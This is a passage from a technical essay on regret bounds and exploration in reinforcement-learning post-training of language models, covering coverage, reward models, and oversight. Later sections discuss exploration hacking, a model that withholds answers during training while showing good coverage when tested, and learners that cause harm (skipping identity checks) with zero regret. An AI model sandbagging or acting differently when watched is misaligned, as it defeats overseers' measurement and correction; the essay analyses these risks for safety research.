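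### Many good completions

If m of the K completions are tied for best, a random sample of about K/m completions will probably include one of them. A learner can draw a somewhat larger sample and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on it. Zhu and Nowak (2020), in *On Regret with Multiple Best Arms*, show that the regret is then of order √(KT/m), up to logarithms, so the effective number of arms is K/m. If 1 per cent of completions are tied for best, a sample of 2,131 is large enough for a billion rounds. With the constant of 18 that Zhu and Nowak quote for MOSS, the average regret per round is at most about 0.03, however large K is.

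Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, whose motivation includes programming and mathematics problems with several correct solutions, sharpen the result to

(K − m)/√(Km) × √T,

again up to logarithms. This is much smaller than the older bound when nearly every arm is good. If one arm in 1,000 is bad, it is smaller by a factor of about 1,000. The improvement applies only to the average over runs. In most runs the sample contains no bad arms and the regret is zero, but in a few it contains some and the regret is of order √T. Ji and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve the better average without some risk of a regret of order √T.

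The learner also has to know roughly how many good completions there are. It may miss them all if it samples too few completions, and it wastes rounds on bad ones if it samples too many. Zhu and Nowak prove that no algorithm can be optimal for every number m of best arms. If an algorithm has regret of order √T whenever half the arms are best, its regret must be linear in T on some problem where only one arm in √T is best. An algorithm designed for the latter case could achieve order T^(3/4). Ji and colleagues show that an algorithm near-optimal when 1 per cent of arms are good must have about ten times the optimal regret, up to logarithmic factors, on some problem where only 0.01 per cent are good.

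This extra regret disappears, up to logarithmic factors, if the learner is given the expected reward of the best arm to within about 1/√T. An automatic checker can sometimes provide that value. If a program earns the maximum reward of 1 for passing every test, and some program passes them all, then the best arm's expected reward is 1.

The bigger obstacle is that K/m counts all strings of tokens equally. Even if a prompt has 10^100 good replies of 100 tokens, K/m is still 10^370. In the terms of the previous section, uniform sampling guarantees a near-optimal mass of only m/K, which is tiny because nearly all strings are gibberish. To benefit from the number of good replies, a learner has to sample from a distribution that favours them.

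### Competing with a spread-out policy

Smoothed regret measures the learner against policies that spread their probability over many arms. Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* for problems where an action is, for example, a number between 0 and 1. Each comparison policy must choose a narrow band of numbers and draw its action from that band at random, rather than choose a single number.

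In one example, the expected loss is 0.25 at the midpoint and rises on either side, except at one secret point where it is 0.10. No algorithm can find that point in a finite number of rounds, so ordinary regret grows by at least 0.15 per round. A single point doesn't change the average loss over a band, so the best band is centred on the midpoint, and a learner can compete with that band.

*Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (Zhu and Mineiro, 2022) compares the learner with the best policy that gives each action at most 1/h times its probability under a fixed base distribution. For text, the base distribution could be a pretrained language model. Then 1/h caps the comparator's coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio between its probability for a completion and the base model's. The best policy under this cap concentrates on the highest-reward fraction h of the base model's output.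 If h is 0.01, the learner has to match the average reward of the best 1 per cent of completions that the base model would write.

Ignoring logarithmic factors and the difficulty of learning to predict rewards, the worst-case regret scales as √(T/h), so 1/h replaces K. If the base distribution is uniform over K arms and h is 1/K, the problem is the ordinary K-armed bandit. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) sets h to m/K instead, which recovers the rates for m good arms and extends them to problems where each prompt has its own set of good completions.

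Zhu and Mineiro's algorithm learns to predict the reward of any completion. In each round, it samples a completion from the base distribution. The further that completion's predicted reward is below the highest predicted reward, the less likely the algorithm is to keep it. If the algorithm rejects the sample, it uses the completion with the highest predicted reward instead.

Their analysis assumes that one of the available predictors gives the correct expected reward for every prompt and completion. The regret bound is √(4TB/h), where B measures how hard the predictor is to learn and is typically the logarithm of the number of predictors. For the billion-parameter network, B is about 11 billion. With h at 0.01, the bound becomes informative after about 4.4 × 10^12 rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues need no assumption about the losses, but their bound also contains the logarithm of the number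 of policies, and their algorithm takes too long to run when there are many policies. If an algorithm has to work for every h at once, the best possible regret rises from order √(T/h) to order (√T)/h, which is ten times larger when h is 0.01.

Smoothed regret removes needles, the rare responses that earn high reward, from the comparator, so they don't weaken the bound. If a base model has essentially no chance of writing the secret passphrase, the best 1 per cent of its attempts all fail. A learner that never finds the passphrase then has almost no smoothed regret, even though it earns almost no reward.

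### Grading texts that the model did not write

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network trained on human judgements, that predicts how people would grade a text. It can score completions that the policy didn't produce, so it could in principle provide full-information feedback. Suppose that its score is within ε of the true reward for every text. Hedge, running on the scores, then has a true regret of at most

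√(T ln K/2) + 2εT.

The 2ε arises because the model's estimate may be ε too low for the best completion and ε too high for the chosen one. For 100-token texts, the first term is 0.02 per round after a million rounds. If ε is 0.05, the second term allows a loss of 0.1 per round, however many rounds there are.

A reward model's error has to be small on every text, not just on average. Suppose a reward model scores every text correctly except one worthless reply, which it scores highest. Its average error is about 10^−470, but a learner that maximises the score will write that reply every time. Checking random samples would almost certainly miss the mistake. A reward model trained only on grades for the policy's own completions also cannot identify a single high-reward text among the others. A reward model restores ln K only if its training data or design supplies information that those grades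 do not.

Written criticism is another form of richer feedback. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) replaces K with the transfer eluder dimension, which roughly measures how wrong a learner can still be about rewards after its beliefs fit the feedback it has received. The regret bound grows as T^(3/4), a slow rate that the paper attributes to its minimal assumptions. The rate improves to √T when there is more structure in how the learner scores its beliefs against the feedback. Under this theory, "The second paragraph contradicts the first" is useful criticism, whereas "I don't like it" may reveal no more than a low grade would.

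Even with perfect scores, Hedge would need a weight for every text. Research on AI debate has tackled this problem. Hazan (2023), in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, describes a debate as a game with perhaps 2^1000 strategies, because a debater may write any sentence. He says none of the algorithms in his own book on the subject are useful for a game this large, because their running time depends on the number of strategies.

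In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, the research behind Hazan's talk, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) give each player an oracle that finds the best argument against everything the opponent has done so far. An oracle that returns the exact best response is not enough, because efficient algorithms can still have regret of order √N in a game with N strategies. Adding a random bonus to each argument's past total before choosing the highest reduces regret to order √(T ln N) over T rounds. For 2^1000 strategies, ln N is about 693, so the average regret over a million rounds is about 0.03 if the constant factor is 1.

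The randomised oracle reduces computing time, but it doesn't reduce the feedback the player needs. After each round, the player observes its whole reward function, which gives the result of every argument it could have made against that opponent. If the player saw only one verdict per debate, the K-armed lower bound would apply again. The analysis also counts each call to the oracle as a single step, although the call searches through all 2^1000 strategies. Chen and colleagues report that adding noise improved debates in some of their experiments, but Hazan says the full algorithm is "not yet practical".

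### Learning from demonstrations

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, asked Christiano whether the number of arms ruined his plan for iterated amplification, in which many copies of a model work together on a hard question and the model then trains on the results. Dai cited a standard bandit bound of 2√(KT ln K). If K was exponentially large, he asked, wouldn't the model need exponentially many graded answers before the guarantee became useful?

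Christiano replied that the two Ks in the formula stand for different things. The K inside the logarithm is the number of hypotheses, which can be exponentially large without loosening the bound much. The K outside measures the difficulty of exploration, or roughly how many options a learner must try at random before it is sure to get a useful signal. The number of possible outputs is only an upper limit on that difficulty. He mentioned Exp4 as the simplest algorithm that separates the two quantities, though not a good one for this purpose.

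He gave two reasons to expect exploration to be manageable. The amplified system could demonstrate a good answer, so the difficulty should depend on how accurately the model imitates that answer, not on the number of possible answers. And many reinforcement learning problems are tractable despite their size, for complicated reasons. He also expected developers to be able to see whether training was working. Because nothing would be working against them, he thought they could rely on experiments instead of a proof. Dai was surprised, since he had assumed the plan needed a provable bound, and asked whether a method that worked well in practice might later meet a much harder task.

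Christiano is right to separate the two quantities. The logarithm is about 11 billion for a billion-parameter network, which is large but not hopeless, whereas 10^470 is hopeless. Demonstrations can also remove most of the search, but only for tasks the amplified system can already do well. A learner that copies them has a guarantee relative to the demonstrator, not to the best possible answer.

Experiments are a weaker substitute for a bound. Developers can check whether a model has reached the level of its demonstrations, but the data won't reveal a much better answer that nobody has tried. In exploration hacking, the main worry of the UK AISI researchers, the model also works against the developers. Even a successful experiment covers only the tasks it tested, which was Dai's concern. Christiano's reply is a good reason to continue the research plan, but it gives no number to replace K.

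Li and colleagues replace K with the mistake-forcing dimension, for a learner that has only demonstrations. Their generator never receives a grade, but it sees one new valid example after each string it writes. The definition uses an adversary that sees each string before choosing the next example. After T rounds, the adversary picks the true language from the candidates that contain all the examples. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes that the adversary can force within T rounds, whatever the generator does. Li and colleagues prove that it equals the number of mistakes the best generator makes in the worst case.

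This number can be small even when there are infinitely many strings. In one of the paper's examples, the strings come in blocks of every size, and each block contains at most one invalid string. A generator that knows T can choose a large enough block and write a different string from it in each round, so it makes at most one mistake.

More generally, suppose the candidate languages have Littlestone dimension d, the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on any learner that predicts whether each string is valid and is then told the answer, when one candidate is always right. For a million candidate languages, d is at most 20. The best generator makes on the order of d log(1 + T/d) mistakes in T rounds. With d = 20, base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, that is about 310 mistakes in a million rounds.

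The generator doesn't have to find one particular string, because any valid new string will do. But it does need a reliable source of valid examples. Li and colleagues construct a class of languages on which a generator makes at most two mistakes if every example is valid, but has a regret of at least T/3 if the examples may be invalid. At a help desk, a reply has to answer the customer's question as well as be true, so what counts as valid would change with every customer, and a reply that was right for one may be useless to the next.

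The table gives the order of each bound, without constants or logarithmic factors in T. N is the number of candidate policies, and the last row is a bound on the number of mistakes.

| Assumption | Bound | What it requires of text | Text that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is linear in d known features | d√T | Features that determine quality exactly | A secret text that the features fit only to within 0.1 |
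| Each position has its own grade | L√(VT) | Tokens whose value does not depend on their neighbours | "Do not delete the backup" |
| The comparator is one of N policies | √(min{K, N} × T ln N) | A short list with a good policy on it | Every policy a large network can represent |
| Each prompt has one correct completion | N + √T | A short list and a unique right answer | A help-desk reply with many good wordings |
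| m of the K completions are equally good | √(KT/m) | Good texts that are common among all strings | 10^100 good replies among 10^470 strings |
| The comparator's density over a base distribution is at most 1/h | √(T/h), times the cost of learning a reward predictor | A base model that often writes good texts | A passphrase the base model never writes |
| A reward model is within ε on every text | √(T ln K) + εT | Accurate scores even for texts unlike any in training | One worthless reply with the highest score |
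| Every round supplies a valid example, and the languages have Littlestone dimension d | d log(1 + T/d) | One lasting standard of validity | Replies that must suit each new customer |

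## Whether the base model already produces good answers

Several of the assumptions that can replace K require good texts to be common under some distribution the learner can sample from. The base model is the natural candidate for that distribution.

Suppose the base model answers a prompt well with probability p. Then n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). To find a good answer with probability at least 1 − δ, it is therefore enough to draw

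n = ln(1/δ)/p

samples. With δ at 5 per cent, this is 300 samples if p is 1 per cent, and 3 × 10^9 if p is 10^(−9). The number of possible texts no longer matters, and 1/p has taken the place of K.

If the same prompt keeps returning and an exact checker grades the answers, the learner can sample until one passes and then repeat it. If each sample passes with probability p, the learner fails 1/p − 1 times on average. When p is 1 per cent, its expected regret is therefore 99, whether it runs for a thousand rounds or a billion. The probability p describes one model on one task, whereas the near-optimal mass γ is what the best sampling distribution guarantees for every reward function in a class.

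The base model's chance of producing a good answer also varies from prompt to prompt. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure a base model by the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of an optimal answer. If the learner draws N answers and keeps the best, it misses the optimal ones with probability at most this average divided by N. But a few hard prompts can dominate the average. If p is 1/2 on 99 per cent of prompts and 10^(−9) on the rest, the average is about ten million, although a handful of samples would be enough for almost every prompt.

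### The coverage coefficient

When rewards are more than pass or fail, it is convenient to compare the base model π₀ with a target policy π* that the learner hopes to match. The coverage coefficient is

C = max over prompts x and completions y of π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x).

If C is 100, the base model writes every text at least a hundredth as often as the target does.

C depends heavily on the choice of target. Suppose that a fraction p = 0.01 of a help-desk model's replies are good. If the target is the same model restricted to its good replies, each of those replies becomes 100 times as probable, so C = 1/p = 100. If the target always sends one particular good reply, word for word, and the base model writes that exact wording with probability 10^(−40), C is 10^40, even though customers would be equally happy with either target.

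Smoothed regret puts a cap on this ratio in advance. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use a penalty instead, as developers commonly do in practice. A policy's score is its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model, where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The policy with the highest score gives each text a probability proportional to

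π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

If rewards lie between 0 and R, this formula raises a text's probability by at most a factor of exp(R/β), so C cannot exceed exp(R/β).

The penalty determines which rare good texts the learner has to find. Suppose that R = 1 and β = 0.05, so that exp(R/β) is about 4.9 × 10^8, and that one text earns 1 and all the others earn 0. If the base model produces the good text once in a million samples, the target produces it 99.8 per cent of the time, and C is about a million. If the base model produces it once in 10^12 samples, the target produces it only 0.05 per cent of the time. In that case, as with smoothed regret, a learner that never finds the text loses almost nothing by this standard.

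### Why sampling can cost more than grading

Foster and colleagues count the answers that must be graded separately from the texts that the model must generate. Their learner can use the language model only through a sampling oracle, which takes a prompt and returns one text with its d features. The learner has no access to a text's features until the oracle returns it. The policies it can learn reweight the base model's texts by a factor of exp(θ·φ(x, y)/β), where φ(x, y) lists the features and θ lists d weights. The best penalised policy has this form whenever the reward is linear in the features.

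In this setting, Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound that they summarise as

number of sampling calls ≳ min{C, exp(R/β)},

where C is the coverage coefficient of the best penalised policy, R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The bound holds even if the learner may sample from any reweighted policy it likes, as well as from the base model.

The exact theorem is somewhat weaker than this summary. It fixes R at 1 and considers all problems with at most Y possible responses and a coverage coefficient of at most C. Any algorithm that succeeds on all of them must either grade at least Y/8 answers or make a number of sampling calls of order

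min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}.

With β at 0.05, 8,000 features and a large C, this is about 22,000 calls, up to a constant, whereas the summary implies 490 million. Both versions grow exponentially as the penalty weakens. Grading an eighth of all possible responses instead is infeasible when there are 10^470 of them.

In the proof, the learner must find one particular response to a single prompt, and the base model rarely generates it. A reweighted policy generates it often only if its weights θ point in nearly the right direction, and guessing that direction takes a number of attempts exponential in d. Otherwise, the learner has to sample from the base model about C times to find the response.

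The number of graded answers, however, need not depend on C. With linear rewards, the learner can infer the weight of each feature from grades for ordinary texts, so it may identify the features of an excellent text long before the model writes one. Passive methods, which grade whatever the current policy writes, do not get this benefit. For one of them, online DPO, Foster and colleagues cite a lower bound of order min{C, exp(R/β)} on the number of graded answers.

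Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, has two phases. In the first, it draws many pairs of texts from the base model and calculates the difference between the features of the two texts in each pair. If earlier pairs already cover that difference, it discards the pair ungraded. For a help desk, it would skip the thousandth rewording of a familiar reply and send the grader only replies that differ in some new respect. The number of graded pairs is bounded by a polynomial in the number of features and the required precision, no matter how many texts the model writes.

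In the second phase, the algorithm repeatedly estimates the weights from all the grades so far and uses them to choose new answers from drafts written by the base model. It accepts a draft with a probability that rises with its predicted reward, but uses a prediction only where the first phase collected enough data to support it. The base model writes about C drafts for each accepted answer.

For a policy within ε of the best penalised score, SpannerSampling needs on the order of

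R²d²/(β × min{ε, β})

graded answers, ignoring logarithms. With 1,000 features, R = 1, and β and ε both at 0.1, this is about 10^8. The corresponding bound on sampling calls is C × R²/β² times the square of the number of graded answers, or about 10^18 × C. The algorithm is efficient in the theorist's sense that the cost is polynomial and has the right dependence on C, but nobody could run it at that price. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the other factors can be reduced. The cost also continues after training, because every answer from the finished policy may take on the order of C drafts.

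Changing the training objective alone cannot achieve the same result in the worst case. Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, that no algorithm can both run fast and use few grades if it draws every graded answer from a policy of the linear form above. SpannerSampling avoids this restriction by selecting among the base model's drafts.

### How coverage decays with length

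A model writes one token at a time, so the ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Suppose the target always picks a particular token at each step, and the base model picks that token 95.2 per cent of the time, a ratio of 1.05. Over 100 tokens the ratios multiply to about 130, and over 1,000 tokens to about 1.5 × 10^21. A base model that is nearly right at every step may therefore have no realistic chance of writing a long text correctly.

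C depends on how many choices can spoil the text, and by how much, so length alone does not make it large. Where several tokens are equally good, the target can keep the base model's probabilities, and the ratio stays close to 1. If a long proof has 20 decisive steps that the base model gets right half the time each, and the rest is routine, C is about a million.

Foster and colleagues also give a version of their algorithm whose computation depends on the largest ratio for a single token. That ratio can be 2 when the ratio for the whole text is 2^L, where L is the number of tokens. Only complete texts receive grades, but the learner can restart from any unfinished draft. The best policy must have the linear form at every token, which in effect means that the features of an unfinished draft must indicate how promising it is. A combination lock provides no such information, and linear rewards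 for complete texts do not guarantee it. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a "proof-of-concept", with much worse dependence on the other quantities than SpannerSampling.

### The base-model barrier

The usual training methods are policy gradients, which make sampled texts more probable in proportion to their reward. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses them in a model where every prompt has exactly one correct text of L tokens, with V choices for each token. The network's features are fixed, and training adjusts only the weights on them. Some setting of the weights scores the correct next token at least μ above every other token when the text so far is correct. The reward is 1 for the whole correct text and 0 for anything else.

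On prompts where the base model writes the correct text with probability at least α, a version of policy gradient needs on the order of (1/α + 1/ε)/μ² graded answers to reach an error of ε, up to logarithmic factors. That is about 12,000 answers when α is 1 per cent, ε is 5 per cent and μ is 0.1. The prompts do not have to repeat, because the margin condition lets what the policy learns on one prompt apply to others.

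To bound the error over all prompts, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu replace α with the likelihood quantile. At level ε, this is the value that the base model's success probability does not exceed on a fraction ε of prompts. Suppose the base model succeeds at least 1 per cent of the time on 95 per cent of prompts and does no better than random typing on the rest. Reducing the overall error to 6 per cent then takes about as many graded answers as before, but reducing it well below 5 per cent may take on the order of V^L, the number of possible texts.

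Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that no other method can avoid this in the worst case. They construct base models of this kind for which every algorithm needs the same number of graded answers, up to logarithmic factors. A matching theorem for pretraining shows that with fewer than about 1/(μ²ε) worked examples, any pretraining method can leave a fraction ε of prompts at the level of random typing. With many more examples than that, ordinary pretraining already brings the error down to about ε. On these worst-case problems, pass/fail training therefore helps very little, because the base model either already solves a prompt or has no practical chance of solving it.

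Real problem sets are probably easier than the theoretical case, because they contain many prompts that a model solves occasionally. The theory also assumes one correct text per prompt, which makes success much rarer than if many wordings were acceptable.

The barrier largely disappears if a checker can confirm after each token that the text is still correct. With L tokens and V choices for each, the number of graded answers then depends on L × V instead of V^L. For 128 tokens with 32 choices each, L × V is 4,096, while V^L is about 10^193.

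Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested the prediction on an artificial task of exactly this size, with prompts that fell into 32 clusters. After pretraining, the model's chance of writing the correct text was below 10^(−12) on four of the clusters. They then trained it for 4,000 steps with 1,024 samples per step. With a single grade per text, none of the four clusters improved, while grading each token raised their average success rate. The failure with single grades was almost certain in advance, because training drew only about 4.1 million samples and the model began with less than a 10^(−12) chance of success per sample on those clusters.

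They also examined Qwen3-8B, an open model, before and after its developers trained it for reasoning. On 500 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each, the trained version was more reliable on most problems, but both versions had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest ones. The test cannot show how close to zero the true rates are, because a model with a 4.6 per cent chance of solving a problem would still fail all 64 attempts about one time in 20.

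### Experiments on the initial success rate

Models that rarely succeed at a task are often weaker in other ways, so it is hard to tell from ordinary training runs whether a low initial success rate causes failure. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the success rate directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The task was to write a particular film quotation, and the reward was pass or fail, with a penalty for rambling. They trained two copies of each model, one unchanged and one that had first practised on the quotation. They measured success rates with 10,000 samples.

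| Model | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after practice | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, after practice | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, after practice | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The Qwen3-1.7B rows are the most informative because the same network went from near failure to near-perfect success when its starting rate rose from 0.48 per cent to 14 per cent. The largest model never wrote the quotation in testing and learned nothing, so its size did not make up for its lack of coverage.

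Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely" without practice, but in their table its success rate rose twentyfold. At a success rate of 0.48 per cent, about 620 samples give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, so this was not strictly a needle-in-a-haystack problem. More training might have been enough, since even Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps before it improved.

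An initial success rate of around 3.5 per cent is not always enough either. Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.92 per cent of attempts before training with pass/fail rewards and in only 10.2 per cent afterwards. These figures are rough because each comes from 128 attempts, but the contrast with the quotation is clear. The initial rate determines how soon the first success occurs, but how much the model gains from each success depends on the training method.

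Partial credit changed both outcomes. For the quotation, Clay and colleagues based the reward on how many single-character edits it would take to turn the model's text into the correct text. This raised Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48 per cent to nearly 50 per cent. For the AIME problem, a second language model gave credit for each of five intermediate results, and the success rate reached 92.2 per cent. Some of the successful solutions combined steps differently from the worked solution the researchers had used for practice.

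Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows, provided that the reward is dense and accurate. Their results support this, but the partial credit supplied much of the missing knowledge. They needed the quotation to measure distance from it, and a correct solution to credit the five steps. An overseer who wants a model to find an answer that nobody knows cannot give this kind of reward. Partial credit can also reward near misses. The practised copy of Qwen3-1.7B wrote the exact quotation less often when trained on edit distance than when trained on pass or fail.

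### Coverage that collapses during training

Repeated sampling always draws from the base model, so p stays the same. Training changes the policy that produces the samples and can make the best answers rarer even while the average reward rises.

For example, a softmax policy might write three replies with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, the average reward is 0.77. Policy gradient changes each reply's score in proportion to the reply's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. For a small learning rate η, the best reply's score rises by 0.039η and the second-best's by 0.089η, because the policy writes the second-best four times as often. The update raises the average reward but makes the best reply slightly less likely.

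The effect is small in this example, but Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which it is catastrophic. The base model gives an optimal answer at least one time in six, so 18 samples would almost certainly include one. They then run REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with exact gradients, which removes sampling noise. To get within ε of the best reward and stay there, the policy must first pass through a stage where the probability of an optimal answer falls as low as exp(−c/√ε), for some constant c. With c = 1 and ε = 0.0001, that is about 10^(−43). The gradient almost vanishes at this stage, so recovery takes exponentially many training steps.

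A penalty for moving away from the base model does not prevent the best answer from becoming exponentially rare. The penalty has to be weak, of order ε, for the policy to get within ε of the best reward, and a penalty that weak has no noticeable effect until the best answer is already that rare.

Huang and colleagues propose reference resets, in which the penalty is for moving away from the most recent policy instead of the original model. The penalty can then be strong, because the policy only has to improve a little between one reset and the next. In the ideal version, each stage multiplies the probability of every text by exp(ηr), where r is its reward and η is now the size of the permitted step, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The best texts gain at every stage. If training carries out each stage accurately enough, the shortfall after t stages is at most

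ln(2A)/(ηt),

where A is the average of 1/p over prompts for the base model. For A = 10^6 and η = 1, the shortfall is at most 0.1 after 145 stages. On most prompts, the policy also remains at least half as likely as the base model to write an optimal answer throughout.

The logarithm makes this look almost independent of the base model, but the accuracy required at each stage does depend on it. Huang and colleagues prove bounds on the number of samples for simplified versions of GRPO and a related algorithm, PPO, and these bounds grow in proportion to A. Resets therefore preserve the base model's coverage but don't add to it. The proofs also assume that rewards are linear in known features.

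The collapse theorem covers one artificial problem, so it does not establish how often collapse happens in practice. A policy can also be stuck while earning nearly the best reward, and users may not notice the difference. The theorem matters most to an overseer who had planned to use the base model's success rate as a guarantee that training will succeed, because good initial coverage is not enough by itself to ensure that.

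### Searching more widely

If a model repeats itself, the grader wastes time on answers that differ only in wording. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, tested a practical relative of SpannerSampling designed to avoid this. The model writes a large pool of answers, and an algorithm selects a few novel ones to grade. It measures novelty using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. An answer counts as novel if its hidden states point in a direction that the answers already selected do not cover.

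For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this method made grading over 50 per cent more efficient than choosing answers from the pool at random, on four sets of mathematics and programming tasks. The gains tended to be largest on the hardest questions. Weak models gained nothing or did worse, presumably because their hidden states are a poor guide to which differences matter. The method also failed when the model generated the pool with a setting that makes its writing more random. Tuyls and colleagues suspect this is because incoherent answers look novel but are no more likely to be right.

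The largest gain came in protein design, where the average number of candidates checked before finding a plausible one fell from 240.3 to 6.7. The checks used computer predictions of protein structure instead of laboratory tests.

These results fit the theory, in which the method reduces the number of answers somebody has to grade, but the model still has to write the whole pool. If the pool contains no correct answer, no method of selecting from it will help.

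Tuyls and colleagues also added a novelty bonus to the reward during training, which can change what the model writes. On AIME 2024, the resulting model was as likely to solve a problem at least once in 80 attempts as a model trained with ordinary GRPO was in 256. Its answers were also less probable under the original model than GRPO's, so training had done more than reinforce the most familiar solutions. This is encouraging, but the test has only 30 questions, and the method needed a checker to separate useful novelty from useless novelty. The researchers leave tasks without a checker to future work.

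### The objection from practical success

Reinforcement learning has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, using far fewer graded answers than there are possible texts. A practitioner might reasonably take this as evidence that the K-armed lower bound is irrelevant or even flawed.

The lower bound applies only to the worst reward function, so these successes cannot contradict it. They do show that the tasks were not needle problems for the models that learned them. When Qwen2-7B learned the film quotation, 1/p was only 28 at the start, although the number of possible texts of that length was astronomical. This also helps explain why Christiano could expect exploration to be manageable when Dai's formula suggested otherwise.

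Experience does support the objection, since training that has worked on thousands of varied tasks will probably work on the next similar one. But the record of successes is a biased sample. When every attempt at a problem fails, pass/fail training has nothing to reinforce, so such problems add little to the record except as questions that a model still cannot answer. A task also counts as a success if training raises the reward from 0.3 to 0.7, even if an undiscovered answer would have received 1. Everyone knows that a reward of 1 is possible on mathematics problems, but nobody may know what reward the best research plan or piece of medical advice would receive.

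### Why measured coverage does not carry over

An overseer could try to turn coverage into a guarantee by measuring it. The developers would draw enough samples to estimate p for each of a few hundred checkable problems, then use 1/p in place of K.

If the model has good coverage on all of 500 randomly chosen prompts, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.6 per cent of prompts from the same source lack it. The likelihood-quantile theorem shows that even this small fraction of prompts can determine how hard it is to reduce the error further. The 0.6 per cent bound also doesn't apply to prompts from other sources.

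Outside mathematics and programming, bad answers that the grader wrongly passes can far outnumber the good ones. Suppose one answer in a million is good and the grader wrongly passes one bad answer in a thousand. About 999 of every 1,000 answers that pass are then bad. More sampling finds more of both kinds, and training reinforces whatever passes. A low p is therefore tolerable only if the grader's false-pass rate is much lower still.

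The measurements are least reliable for a model that avoids certain answers during training. If a model could solve a problem in 10 per cent of attempts but solves it in only one in a billion, the number of samples needed to find a solution rises from 30 to 3 billion. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also show good coverage then and withhold the same answers in training.

Clay and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how hard such avoidance would be to undo. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make the correct answer to the AIME problem less likely, which reduced its success rate to zero. Reinforcement learning did not bring the answer back, with or without partial credit. With partial credit, the model's average reward rose to about 0.6, so it relearned many intermediate steps, but it still never gave the correct final answer in 128 attempts.

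The researchers suppressed this answer themselves, and a model that withheld answers strategically might behave differently. But the experiment shows that reward can rise even when the answer that matters never appears. The exploration guarantee missing from UK AISI's safety-case sketch would have to bound p from below for a model like this. The developers could not get that bound from ordinary samples, because the model controls what those samples contain.

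## From a bound on regret to a bound on harm

Overseers ultimately want to limit cumulative harm, the sum over all rounds of the harm done by the completions the model actually produces. One line of arithmetic relates this sum to regret, but a learner with zero regret can still do a great deal of harm.

### The harm identity

Let h_t(y) be the harm that completion y would do in round t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let its reward be 1 − h_t(y). If we put this reward into the definition of regret, the ones cancel, which leaves

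Σ h_t(y_t) = Σ h_t(y*) + R(T).

The learner's cumulative harm equals the comparator's harm plus the regret, so any upper bound on regret gives an upper bound on harm.

Most real rewards also count usefulness. If the reward is usefulness minus harm, the right-hand side gains a third term, the learner's total usefulness minus the comparator's. A learner with zero regret can do more harm than its comparator if it is more useful by the same amount. For example, a help-desk model that gains 0.02 units of usefulness per reply by skipping identity checks could do 20,000 units of extra harm over a million rounds with zero regret.

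Even if the reward measures nothing but harm, low regret limits harm only when the comparator does almost no harm, the feedback registers harm, no single output does too much of it, and people can undo the damage.

Suppose a company measures its help-desk model against the best of 20 earlier versions, and that best version reveals another customer's address in one reply out of 1,000. A model that matches it exactly has zero regret but reveals 1,000 addresses over a million rounds. Several of the assumptions that can replace K use a weaker comparator, such as the best policy on a short list or the best 1 per cent of a base model's output. This shrinks the regret term but may increase the comparator's harm.

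Feedback can also miss harm. Customers might give top marks to a reply that tells them to switch off two-factor authentication, because doing so gets them into their accounts at once. If thieves exploit the change months later, the grades won't reflect it. The learner then has zero regret on the recorded rewards, even though the true harm grows with every such reply.

The regret bound grows when overseers grade only some of the outputs. Christiano pointed out to Dai that grading a random fraction x of decisions multiplies the regret on those decisions by 1/x. Plaut and colleagues prove a version of this for an algorithm that normally learns the correct action after every round. Suppose its regret over k rounds is at most R(k), where R is concave. If it instead learns the correct action in a random k out of T rounds on average, its total regret is at most (T/k) × R(k). With R(k) = √k and 100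 million rounds, checking one round in 100 raises the bound from 10,000 to 100,000.

A bound on regret limits harm only if the harm from each decision is also capped, and keeping rewards between 0 and 1 doesn't cap it. A grader might give 0 both to a rude reply and to one that deletes the customer database, in which case the two count equally toward regret. The overseers could rescale the grades so that a loss of 1 represents the worst possible harm, say £10 million, but a regret of 10,000 could then mean £100 billion of damage. This is why Christiano's low-stakes target contains the factor ρ, the largest loss that one decision can cause.

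Irreversible damage causes a different problem. Plaut and colleagues illustrate it with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which. Some definitions of regret compare the learner with what the comparator would have done in the situations the learner reached. Under these definitions, a learner in Hell incurs no regret there, because no action would help. If the learner and the comparator instead each follow their own path from the same start, the learner's regret is T − 1.

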